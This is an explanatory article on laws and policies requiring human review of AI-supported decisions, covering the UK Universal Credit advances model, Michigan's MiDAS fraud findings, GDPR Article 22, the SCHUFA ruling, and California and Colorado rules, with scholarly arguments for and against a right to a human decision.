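# Human review of AI-supported decisions: when an AI output may be the sole basis for a decision and when it may not

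## What the rule says and where it came from

Many laws and organisational policies let an artificial intelligence (AI) system inform a decision about a person but forbid basing the decision on its output alone. Versions of this rule cover dismissals, loans, welfare payments and other decisions that can change a person's life. France enacted an early version in January 1978. The best known today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The versions differ on who must act, when, and how much a human must contribute. Two benefits systems, one British and one American, show why those differences matter.

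### A fraud flag in Britain and in Michigan

People who claim Universal Credit, a UK benefit for those out of work or on low incomes, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, a machine learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff, according to the legal magazine Counsel. An official then looks at all the available information and approves or declines the request. The official does not see the risk rating, and cannot tell whether the model flagged the request because the department mixes flagged requests with a control group.

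The score triggers a check but does not decide the claim. Even when an official approves a flagged request, the money typically arrives a day later than it does for requests that go through automatically. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model flags non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and that officials rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. The department does not publish how many requests the model flags, so outsiders cannot work out how often officials approve flagged requests. The department's record describes every payment decision as human, yet it also mentions requests that are "approved automatically". Officials seem to make all the refusals, but some approvals involve no official.

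Michigan's unemployment agency gave its software a much larger role. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged suspicious claims and, in tens of thousands of cases, also issued the fraud finding. Northern Express (2025) describes one claimant who worked part-time while drawing benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. Because the figures did not match, MiDAS recorded fraud, and no human reviewed the finding. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

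The state later reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made by itself. It also reversed 44 percent of another 22,589 cases, in which the computer had raised the suspicion and an investigator had then taken over. The difference between the two rates does not reliably measure the effect of human review, since nothing suggests that the agency assigned cases to the two groups at random. A 44 percent reversal rate is also high for a process that included an investigator. Most of the reversed cases did involve an overpayment, but not an intent to defraud, which a mismatch between two sets of pay figures cannot establish.

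Some sources give a higher error rate of 93 percent, including an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), which also gives figures of about 40,000 people wrongly accused and a $20 million settlement. The 93 percent comes from an earlier, smaller review of computer-only cases, which was reported by the Associated Press (2017).

### The terms

An output is anything a system produces for use in a decision, such as a score, ranking, classification, recommendation or draft. The British fraud probability and the Michigan fraud finding are both outputs. The EU's AI Act, its 2024 regulation of AI systems, is similarly broad. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* list predictions, content, recommendations and decisions among the things an AI system can generate. An output's legal position therefore depends on what the organisation does with it, not on the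 fact that it is an output.

"Decision" is harder to define. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an early analysis of the European rule, takes it to mean adopting a stance towards a person that binds the decision-maker to some degree, so that action is likely to follow. On that view, an organisation cannot escape the rule by calling its decision a plan or advice. An output is the sole basis of a decision when nothing else of substance determines the result. In data protection law this is called a solely automated decision, and courts have had to decide how much human input takes a decision out of that category.

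The reviewer is the person who checks an output, before or after the decision, and overrides it by deciding differently. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect, as the British official does with a flagged request. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of clinical trials, where software could process most reports of non-serious side effects and pass the ones it cannot interpret to a person. They would use on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems and put a human in the loop where the risk is medium or high.

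The AI Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If an employer buys software to screen job applications, the employer is the deployer and the vendor is the provider. One body can be both. The Department for Work and Pensions reports no third-party involvement in its advances model, so it would be both provider and deployer if the Act applied in the UK.

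### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The French law followed a public row over SAFARI, a population file that the state had put together in secret. In March 1974 *Le Monde* ran a headline that played on the file's name to suggest a hunt for the French. As Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté*, the government renamed the file and set up a commission, which worked in the open and reported in September 1975. A bill followed, and a document from the 1977–78 session of the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, describes the danger of forming a stereotyped and false image of a person from a mass of scattered data "par le seul recours à l'informatique" (by recourse to computing alone).

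Parliament settled the final text in December 1977, and it became law on 6 January 1978. Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is stricter for courts than for everyone else. A court decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour may not be based at all on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, such processing may not be the *sole* basis ("seul fondement"). A ministry or a bank could therefore base a decision partly on a computer-made profile, but a judge could not. Modern summaries sometimes confuse the two rules. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) applies "solely" to court decisions, where the French text does not have it.

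Article 3 of the same law gave everyone a right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. In April 2018, while France was adapting its law to the GDPR, a parliamentary committee adopted Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which kept the stricter treatment of courts and reworded the general rule to cover any other decision with legal or significant effects.

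Bygrave counts fewer than a handful of countries that copied France before 1995, including Portugal and Spain. The idea spread because the European Commission took it up for a directive on data protection. The Commission's 1990 draft stayed close to the French wording, down to the phrase "sole basis". Its 1992 draft covered only decisions that adversely affected the person. According to the commentary on that draft, which Bygrave quotes, data processing may help with a decision, "but it cannot be the end of the matter".

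The Commission gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on the results of a computerised psychological test. It was less strict about lending. A bank could approve a loan based on an automatic risk score, but after a bad score it had to protect the applicant's interests, for instance by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The British advances model, three decades later, works in much the same way.

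Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, which the EU adopted in October 1995, dropped the word "adversely". It required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to decisions that produced legal effects or significantly affected them, and that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. The requirement to evaluate personal aspects narrowed the rule considerably. Article 15 did not apply to a cash machine that refused money because the account was empty, but it could apply to an automated refusal based on an analysis of someone's payment history. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it did not apply if any one of its conditions was unmet. National laws also differed on how the right worked. Norway gave people a right that they had to exercise, while Belgium prohibited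 the decisions directly.

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 to replace the Directive. It has applied since May 2018 and needs no national laws to implement it. Article 22(1) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives a person the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing". Such processing can include profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The right applies when the decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". Rijo quotes the two examples in the regulation's preamble: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

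Article 22 of the GDPR drops the 1995 Directive's list of personal aspects. Profiling was in effect a condition under the Directive but is now just one example of what the rule covers, so the wording can also apply to automated decisions that involve no judgement of character. The new word "similarly" means that other effects must be comparable in seriousness to a legal one. Calling the rule a right left open the old question of whether a person has to object before it protects them. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a doctrinal study, concludes that the EU Court of Justice has now settled this and that Article 22(1) works as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but Rijo reports that new Articles 22A to 22D have permitted most significant automated decisions there since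 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards.

### Four forms of the rule

Article 22 is one way to write the requirement. Across the EU and the United States it now takes four forms:

- A ban on sole reliance: California's SB 947 will stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as CDF Labor Law explains in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).
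- A duty to have a person decide: Michigan's agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff, according to its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).
- A duty to build systems that people can oversee: Article 14 of the AI Act sets this requirement for high-risk systems, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
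- A right to human review afterwards: where a contract or consent permits a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) records that the California bill became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely *solely* on the system for a dismissal. An employer who relies on it *primarily* may still dismiss the employee, but must provide a written notice and, on request, a description of the data behind the decision. CDF Labor Law adds that human review requirements also apply in that case. The earlier version that the California State Assembly analysed also covered deactivation, or cutting a worker off from a platform, but the final summary of the law no longer mentions it.

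A duty to have a person decide looks stricter, because the organisation cannot comply merely by adding a second factor to the computer's result. Michigan's version also has some legal force, since the agency agreed to codify its reforms to settle a federal lawsuit, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Even so, a caseworker could satisfy the wording of such a duty but defeat its purpose by signing whatever the software suggests. The AI Act's design duty applies before a system reaches its users. It can make oversight possible, but it does not oblige anyone to read what the system shows them.

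Policy documents often simplify all this to the principle that AI should support human decision-makers and not replace them. Kandikatla and Radeljić adopt it in nearly those words, and a spokesperson for the British department told reporters that "real people always make the final call". The principle can guide a designer, or a judge interpreting an unclear statute, but a claimant cannot enforce it on its own because it does not specify who must step in or what happens if nobody does. SB 947 specifies both. It binds employers, and California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can pursue an employer who breaks it. The remedies include a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

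The Michigan claimant's case would have gone differently under each of the four forms. Under a duty to have a person decide, a trained employee would have had to consider her pay figures before any finding of fraud, and might have noticed that one set was the other averaged over two weeks. A ban on sole reliance would also have stopped the automatic finding, though the agency might have complied with much less than a full review of her file. A design duty could have ensured that staff could see which figures clashed. A right to review afterwards would have left her closer to her actual position, with a fraud finding already against her and the need to get someone to review it.

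## Why require a human at all

Laws that require a person to take part in a decision rarely explain what that person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes nine possible roles, with different requirements. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify a decision needs to understand how the system reached it but does not need the power to change it, while someone who is there to take the blame only has to be present.

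Lawmakers have required human involvement for reasons beyond preventing errors. Shany's 2023 essay, *From digital rights to international human rights*, lists the concerns behind such laws, including arbitrary and unaccountable decisions, discrimination, people's inability to take part, and the indignity of judging people by their data. Some of these concerns would fade if systems became accurate enough, but others would remain even if a system never made a mistake.

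### Catching errors

The simplest reason to require a human is that software makes mistakes and a person may notice them. This works only if the reviewer examines the case, has the power to change the result, and corrects more errors than they introduce.

That last condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong results but also overturns 5 percent of the right ones fixes 50 errors and adds 45, so the total falls only to 95. If a better version of the software gets only 20 cases wrong, the same reviewer fixes 10 errors and adds 49, and the total rises to 59. At those rates, review reduces errors only while the software is wrong in more than one case in eleven. The rates are invented, but *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) concludes that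 most research finds people unable to do this job reliably.

A system that does better than people overall may still handle some groups badly. Crootof and colleagues point out that facial recognition has made more mistakes with Black women than with White men. A reviewer could be worth having for the groups that a system handles badly. Errors also differ in seriousness, and an agency might accept several missed frauds to avoid one false accusation. These are still questions about performance, which testing can answer. If the software does better than the reviewer for every group and every serious kind of error, performance is no longer a reason to keep the reviewer.

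### Unusual cases

A system can be accurate in general and still fail when a case depends on something its designers did not consider. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or for a clinic that cannot provide them. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate or choose a different treatment.

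A reviewer of a benefit claim or a job application needs information that the AI system did not have, which usually means hearing from the person concerned. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it cannot tell that a relevant fact is missing, however carefully they read.

Better average accuracy weakens this reason less, because rare cases hardly affect an average. A system that is right 99 percent of the time could still be wrong about nearly everyone in an unusual situation. Still, the reason depends on performance, since designers could add a question about transfusions to the software or have it pass unfamiliar cases to a person. Reviewers can also adjust too freely. Everyone's circumstances differ in some way, and Crootof and colleagues warn that if reviewers tailor every decision, the system no longer treats like cases alike.

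### Treating a person as an individual

Some people object to automated decisions even when the result is correct. They argue that when a system decides something important about a person, it reduces that person to a set of data. Bygrave called this set a "data shadow" and saw it as a threat to human dignity.

Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of the argument that human decisions are more respectful. In the strong version, a decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. In the weaker version, which they find more palatable, respect comes from what the human does, such as listening to the person or considering their circumstances. The strong version does not depend on accuracy, and the weaker one depends on it only in part, because people may value a chance to speak even when it does not change the result. An official who approves a long list of outputs without considering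 the people affected provides little of the respect that either version describes.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) argues that automation shifts decisions towards whatever is easy to quantify. Databases record what people did but often not why they did it. Michigan's pay figures, for instance, could not show whether claimants meant to deceive anyone. More data might help a system predict intent, but Solove and Matsumi think judging people also takes emotion and moral judgement, which algorithms may never be able to supply.

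The case for requiring a human seems strongest in courts. Crootof and colleagues doubt that software will predict reoffending better than a judge, but write that even if it did, dignity and the need for justification might be reasons to keep the judge in a central role. The French law of 1978 was similarly stricter with courts than with ministries and banks.

### Giving reasons

A person who loses a job or a benefit needs some explanation of why and how the decision was made in order to accept it or contest it effectively. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, starts from the view that a right to contest automated decisions serves to correct errors, prevent unjust outcomes and make decisions more consistent.

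To meet this need, a human must understand the grounds for the output, accept them as their own and be able to defend them if asked. A plan in Nevada shows how difficult that could be. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would sign the ruling or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes.

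The referee's name would appear on reasons written by software. A referee who already knew the case might be able to defend those reasons, but five minutes is not long to read a transcript and check an argument against it. Investigating every disagreement with the tool could improve it, but also gives referees a reason to agree with it. Crootof and colleagues call an explanation that a human adds without understanding the output "little more than a post hoc rationalization". Such an explanation can still make a decision look more legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more.

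Accuracy does not meet the need for reasons, because a correct result can come from a process that nobody can explain. A system that explained its results well might meet some of that need. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the usual technical explanations are not sufficient. A claimant might also need to know, for example, whether an equally accurate model would have given them a different result. The paper questions whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it cannot support a proper challenge to it.

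### Keeping someone answerable

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an automated system does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. The developer did not foresee the result, the operator did not choose it, and the software cannot be punished. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), researchers introduced the concept of "meaningful human control" to close such gaps.

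Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises an influential account of meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. Crootof and colleagues set a similar test for individual reviewers, who can legitimately be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, a reviewer may become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they could not have prevented.

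The need for accountability is almost as strong when a system becomes more accurate, because someone still has to answer for the wrongs that remain. However, accountability does not clearly require a person to review every case. A senior official who approved the system, set its limits and could switch it off might be a better person to hold responsible than a junior employee who approved one output among hundreds.

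### Exercising a discretion

Administrative law gives public bodies an extra reason to require a human. When a statute gives an official discretion, meaning a choice between lawful outcomes, the official is generally expected to exercise it rather than apply a fixed rule automatically. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed a ministry to follow a general policy on grants as long as it was willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. By the same logic, an official could take an AI system's score into account but could not let it decide every case.

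Green explains that officials have discretion because public policies often have vague or conflicting goals, and because social workers, judges and police officers meet situations that rule-makers did not anticipate. They have to treat people equally while also responding to individual needs, and there is no formula for balancing the two. An official who uses an algorithm would therefore have to look at the particular case and be willing to depart from the output.

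The principle concerns who holds the power to decide, so it holds whether or not the official is more accurate than the software. But a legislature can change the statute to authorise an automated decision, and where the law sets a fixed test, such as an income limit, there may be no discretion to exercise. The principle also does not apply to a private bank or employer, so it cannot explain a general rule like Article 22 of the GDPR.

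### When a law does not name the role

These reasons can conflict, and a law that requires "a human" without saying why leaves organisations to guess which one matters. Crootof and colleagues call one common mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm, add a human who seems to have the matching strength, and assume the combination will have the advantages of both. But automation changes the human's job, often into one that people do badly, such as staying alert while a machine works.

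The oversight requirement in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mixed different aims. Protecting health and safety mostly means correcting errors, while protecting fundamental rights can also involve dignity. A hospital that wanted to correct errors would measure whether reviewers made its results more accurate, but it would learn little from this about whether patients had a chance to put their case or received reasons they could understand.

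Some human roles have little to do with the person affected by the decision. A human may be there to slow a system down, take over when it breaks, help people use it, protect a profession's jobs or simply show that somebody has done something. Professionals who want to keep their jobs may say that they are needed to catch errors. If errors are the real concern, a legislature could require more accurate software instead, which might eliminate some of those jobs. Crootof and colleagues do not object to protecting jobs, but they want lawmakers to state that aim openly so that people can debate it.

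The three scholars recommend that a law should state the human's role or require the organisation that designs or uses the system to state it. Regulators could then check whether the human had the right powers and penalise organisations that described the role inaccurately. The scholars take no collective position on when a human should decide, partly because they say they generally cannot agree.

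### Huq's case against a general right

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that none of the usual reasons justifies a general right to have a human decide. He focuses mainly on high-volume government decisions with plenty of past data, such as those on bail and welfare. People shape every AI system used for these decisions when they choose its data and goals. Huq therefore reasons that the right is meaningful only if it requires human judgement after the system has classified a particular person.

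Huq thinks machines are often more accurate than humans. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which following an algorithm's predictions could have cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 percent. Adding a human afterwards may make results worse, and studies of probation officers found that their overrides reduced accuracy. Huq also points to the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, sentencing differences between judges grew and in some places almost doubled. This is weaker evidence, because a difference between two sentences does not show which one was wrong. Huq concedes that disparities alone do not prove an arrangement is flawed.

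He then discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. A right to human review seems well suited to her case, but Huq asks who else would use it. He imagines a group of "Elizabeth Taylors" whom the system had correctly refused. Some of them would appeal too, and some would win. People with more money or education might also be more likely to appeal, whether or not they had a good case. Huq is concerned with the total number of wrongful decisions, and he argues that auditing and repairing the system would usually reduce it more than individual reviews would.

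He is also unpersuaded by the argument from dignity. A hurried official, who is a stranger, may examine someone's failings in public and may simply dislike that person. An impersonal system could be less humiliating. As for reasons, governments already make many decisions without giving any, and the designers of an algorithm build their reasons into it in advance.

Huq comes closest to accepting the demand for individual treatment when a decision assigns blame for something in the past. He gives the example of a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on what the screen was showing. The owner, who is elsewhere and relies on the nine-tenths figure, would believe the screen was blue whatever it showed. Statistics like the owner's can be good enough for a prediction, but penalties based on them do not deter, because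 they do not depend on what the person did. This distinction matters for a fraud finding, which is a judgement about past conduct. Still, Huq thinks it cannot support a general right, since governments mostly use machine learning to predict, and software can also use evidence about the individual.

Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. He argues that machines are unsuitable where there is too little data, where nobody can define what to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component.

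In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq's argument and goes further, suggesting that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. He mentions that eBay customers who use its automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers are apparently more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. This shows that people can be content with automation when they disagree over a purchase, but losing a home or a job is much more serious.

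### The replies

Much of the case for machines is that humans often decide badly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that people can be inconsistent, opaque and unreliable, and that they use mental shortcuts that produce biased results. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Solove and Matsumi quote, calls unwanted variation in people's judgements "noise" and says that algorithms can remove it.

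Solove and Matsumi call this the "Awful Human Argument" and do not dispute that human decisions can be awful. They object that machines make a different kind of decision, so comparing error rates can mislead. Such a comparison counts only the outcomes someone chose to measure. For example, a hiring system might predict very well how long applicants will stay in a job without helping an employer decide whether length of service is a fair basis for choosing between them. Solove and Matsumi do not answer Huq by name, and he could accept much of their argument, since he also excludes ethical decisions.

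Green cites Huq and agrees that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but maintains that justice for individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or context. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it first looks, and depends largely on how many everyday decisions have an ethical component. A fraud finding depends on intent, and a dismissal may depend on whether the punishment fits the misconduct. If decisions like these count, Huq's exception could cover a large part of what Article 22 protects. The technical side of Huq's argument is also dated, because he was writing about predictive tools, years before Nevada planned to have software draft reasoned rulings from transcripts. But software's ability to write about fairness does not settle whose view of fairness should prevail.

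Another reply is that people, though biased and inconsistent, are less likely to repeat the same error in every case. If an algorithm wrongly treats mismatched pay figures as fraud, it will do so for every claimant whose figures do not match. A hundred officials would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same one. Some claimants would get the right answer, and the differences between officials' decisions might reveal that something was wrong. Michigan's software made more false accusations than a single careless official easily could have.

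This reply has weaknesses too. Officials who share a prejudice or the same bad training can repeat an error just as widely, and inconsistency is unfair to people whose cases go to harsher officials. Huq would add that a single faulty rule is easier to correct than the habits of a hundred people. Varied judgement also stops being an advantage if every reviewer starts from the same output and defers to it. In Michigan, many of the fraud findings that the state later reversed had involved a human investigator.

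*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) suggests a compromise in which human experts judge only appealed cases. This would spare them from reviewing everything and leave most of a good system's correct decisions alone. But it would protect only the people who appeal, and nobody had appealed the fraud findings that Michigan reversed in its later review.

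## When a decision counts as resting on the output alone

Before anyone can rely on a rule about automated decisions, they have to show that the output carried enough weight for the rule to apply. Laws set that weight at different levels. From the narrowest wording to the widest, the main tests are:

- "Solely", in Article 22 of the GDPR: nothing else of substance determined the decision.
- "Substantially replace", in California's privacy regulations from 1 January 2027: a business used the output to make the decision without a defined level of human involvement.
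- "Primarily", in California's SB 947 on discipline and dismissal: on an ordinary reading, the output counted for more than anything else.
- "A principal basis", in US federal policy on agencies' own use of AI: the output was one of the main grounds.
- "Materially influence", in Colorado's SB 26-189 from 1 January 2027: the output played more than a minimal part and affected the result.

Laws with a wider test tend to impose lighter duties, so a wider test does not make a law stricter overall. An EU employer that bases a decision solely on an AI output breaks the law unless an exception applies. An employer whose decision meets Colorado's test may keep using the software, but must give notice, explain a rejection and usually offer human review on request. A ban on every decision that meets Colorado's test would rule out most uses of scores in hiring and lending.

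European authorities have not read "solely" in Article 22 GDPR literally, since any employee who clicked a button would then be enough to take a decision outside the rule. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* concludes from court and regulatory decisions that a nominal review does not count if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. UK statute likewise treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". A harder problem is identifying which step was the decision when an output passes through several people.

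### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. It uses records about a person, and the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics, to calculate how likely the person is to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete some entries as incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

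OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. The authority took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ challenged it in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court was concerned that Article 22 might not protect OQ against either company, even though the score had practically settled the matter. A human might have taken part in the lender's decision to refuse OQ, and SCHUFA denied that its scoring, which involved no human, was a decision. The court therefore asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

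The Court answered in December 2023, in Case C-634/21, by taking the conditions of Article 22(1) one at a time. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a probability about a person. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, including profiling. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was automated profiling.

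The third condition is a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that, in practice, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The score itself therefore had a significant effect, regardless of who signed the refusal.

The Court also considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because the GDPR's specific right to one applies only to automated decisions. The lender might have owed an explanation, but would not normally have had the information to give it. The Court concluded that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

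The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring, because one of the exceptions in Article 22 could still apply. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to check whether a German statute on scoring provided one.

The legal position of an organisation that sells scores depends on how its customers use them. Suppose an agency sends the same score to two banks. One refuses nearly everyone below 60, while the other treats a low score as a reason to look at the applicant's bank statements. On the Court's reasoning, the agency has taken an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. To know its legal position, the agency has to find out how each customer uses the score, through its contracts or through data on refusals.

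The Court did not define "strongly". It relied on a finding about low scores only, so a score can presumably qualify even if a high one does not guarantee a loan. Refusal in almost all low-score cases is clearly enough, but refusal in 60 percent of them might not be, and a supplier of such a score has little guidance.

The Court's reasoning is not specific to credit. Companies also sell scores for tenants, job applicants and suspected fraud, and the recipients may follow them just as closely. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the ruling covers intermediate outputs in general where they materially shape a later result. It is less certain whether the ruling applies when a score passes between two departments of one organisation. The gap in legal protection that worried the Court would be smaller in that case, because the organisation that refuses the loan also holds the information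 about the score.

SCHUFA also complicates the order of the five tests. A human at the bank may have looked at OQ's file, but the case could still fall under "solely" because the Court treated the earlier scoring, which involved no human, as the decision. For scores that one organisation buys from another, the European test is now closer to "primarily".

### California's test of human involvement

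California's regulations define their key phrase by what the human does. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For human involvement to exist, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
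- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The person has to meet all three requirements. A recruiter who does not know whether 83 is a percentage of correct answers or a rank among applicants fails the first. A recruiter who understands the number but reads nothing else in the file fails the second if the file contains other relevant information. A junior employee who reads everything but needs a manager's permission to disagree may fail the third.

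If the business passes the test, its system does not count as automated decision-making technology under the regulations, and the duties attached to that label do not apply. Employers therefore benefit greatly from passing. The test covers the reviewer's knowledge, conduct and authority, but not how much weight the output carries in the decision. A recruiter who studies each file and then follows the score every time would seem to pass. A regulator might doubt that such a recruiter was really analysing anything, but the regulations set no maximum rate of agreement.

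An earlier draft of the California privacy agency's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision by supplying a key factor in it. That would have included many scores that a person reads and weighs. The agency dropped this part in 2025.

The regulations apply only to businesses that meet certain thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan lists these as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also covers non-profit organisations.

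### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. Under the Act, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome. The Act lists constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying as ways of affecting the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

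An output can meet this test even when people do most of the deciding. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes an employer that gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. The draft uses this example to show what to tell a rejected applicant, so the department evidently thought the law would apply.

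Industry groups objected to the breadth of the test from the start. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, compared it unfavourably with California's test in *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking*. It wanted the rules to presume that a general-purpose AI tool falls outside the law whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output.

Colorado's attorney general adopted nearly the opposite presumption on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the new Rule 6.2, which presumes that an output is a material influence if it gives a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews it "before or during the decision-making process", unless the organisation shows otherwise. If an employer's recruiter has seen a candidate's score during that process, the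 score is therefore presumed to have mattered. The rules were not yet final in early December, and a court order has paused enforcement of the law.

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Staney lists these kinds:

- the person independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology);
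- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- they had the authority to carry out their own review;
- they had expertise in the subject;
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. If a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score, the presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption. Staney quotes the employment law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

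The presumption settles only whether the law covers the tool. It does not mean that the decision was wrong or that anyone discriminated.

### The objections from both sides

The rules changed several times before November. The August draft offered two standards that differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), the second would make it easier for a business to argue that its technology fell outside the law. The department chose the second, and an interim draft followed in October.

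The US Chamber of Commerce supported that choice but objected to the October version of the presumption, which treated an output the decision-maker had reviewed as a material influence if it was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer had independently reached the same conclusion as the software. This would happen more often with better software, so the rule would penalise accuracy. It would also give employers less reason to pay for human review.

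A small calculation supports the first part of this objection. If a reviewer and a tool each choose correctly between two options 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 81 percent of cases and both will be wrong in 1 percent. They will therefore agree 82 percent of the time even if the reviewer ignores the tool, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the tool influenced the reviewer.

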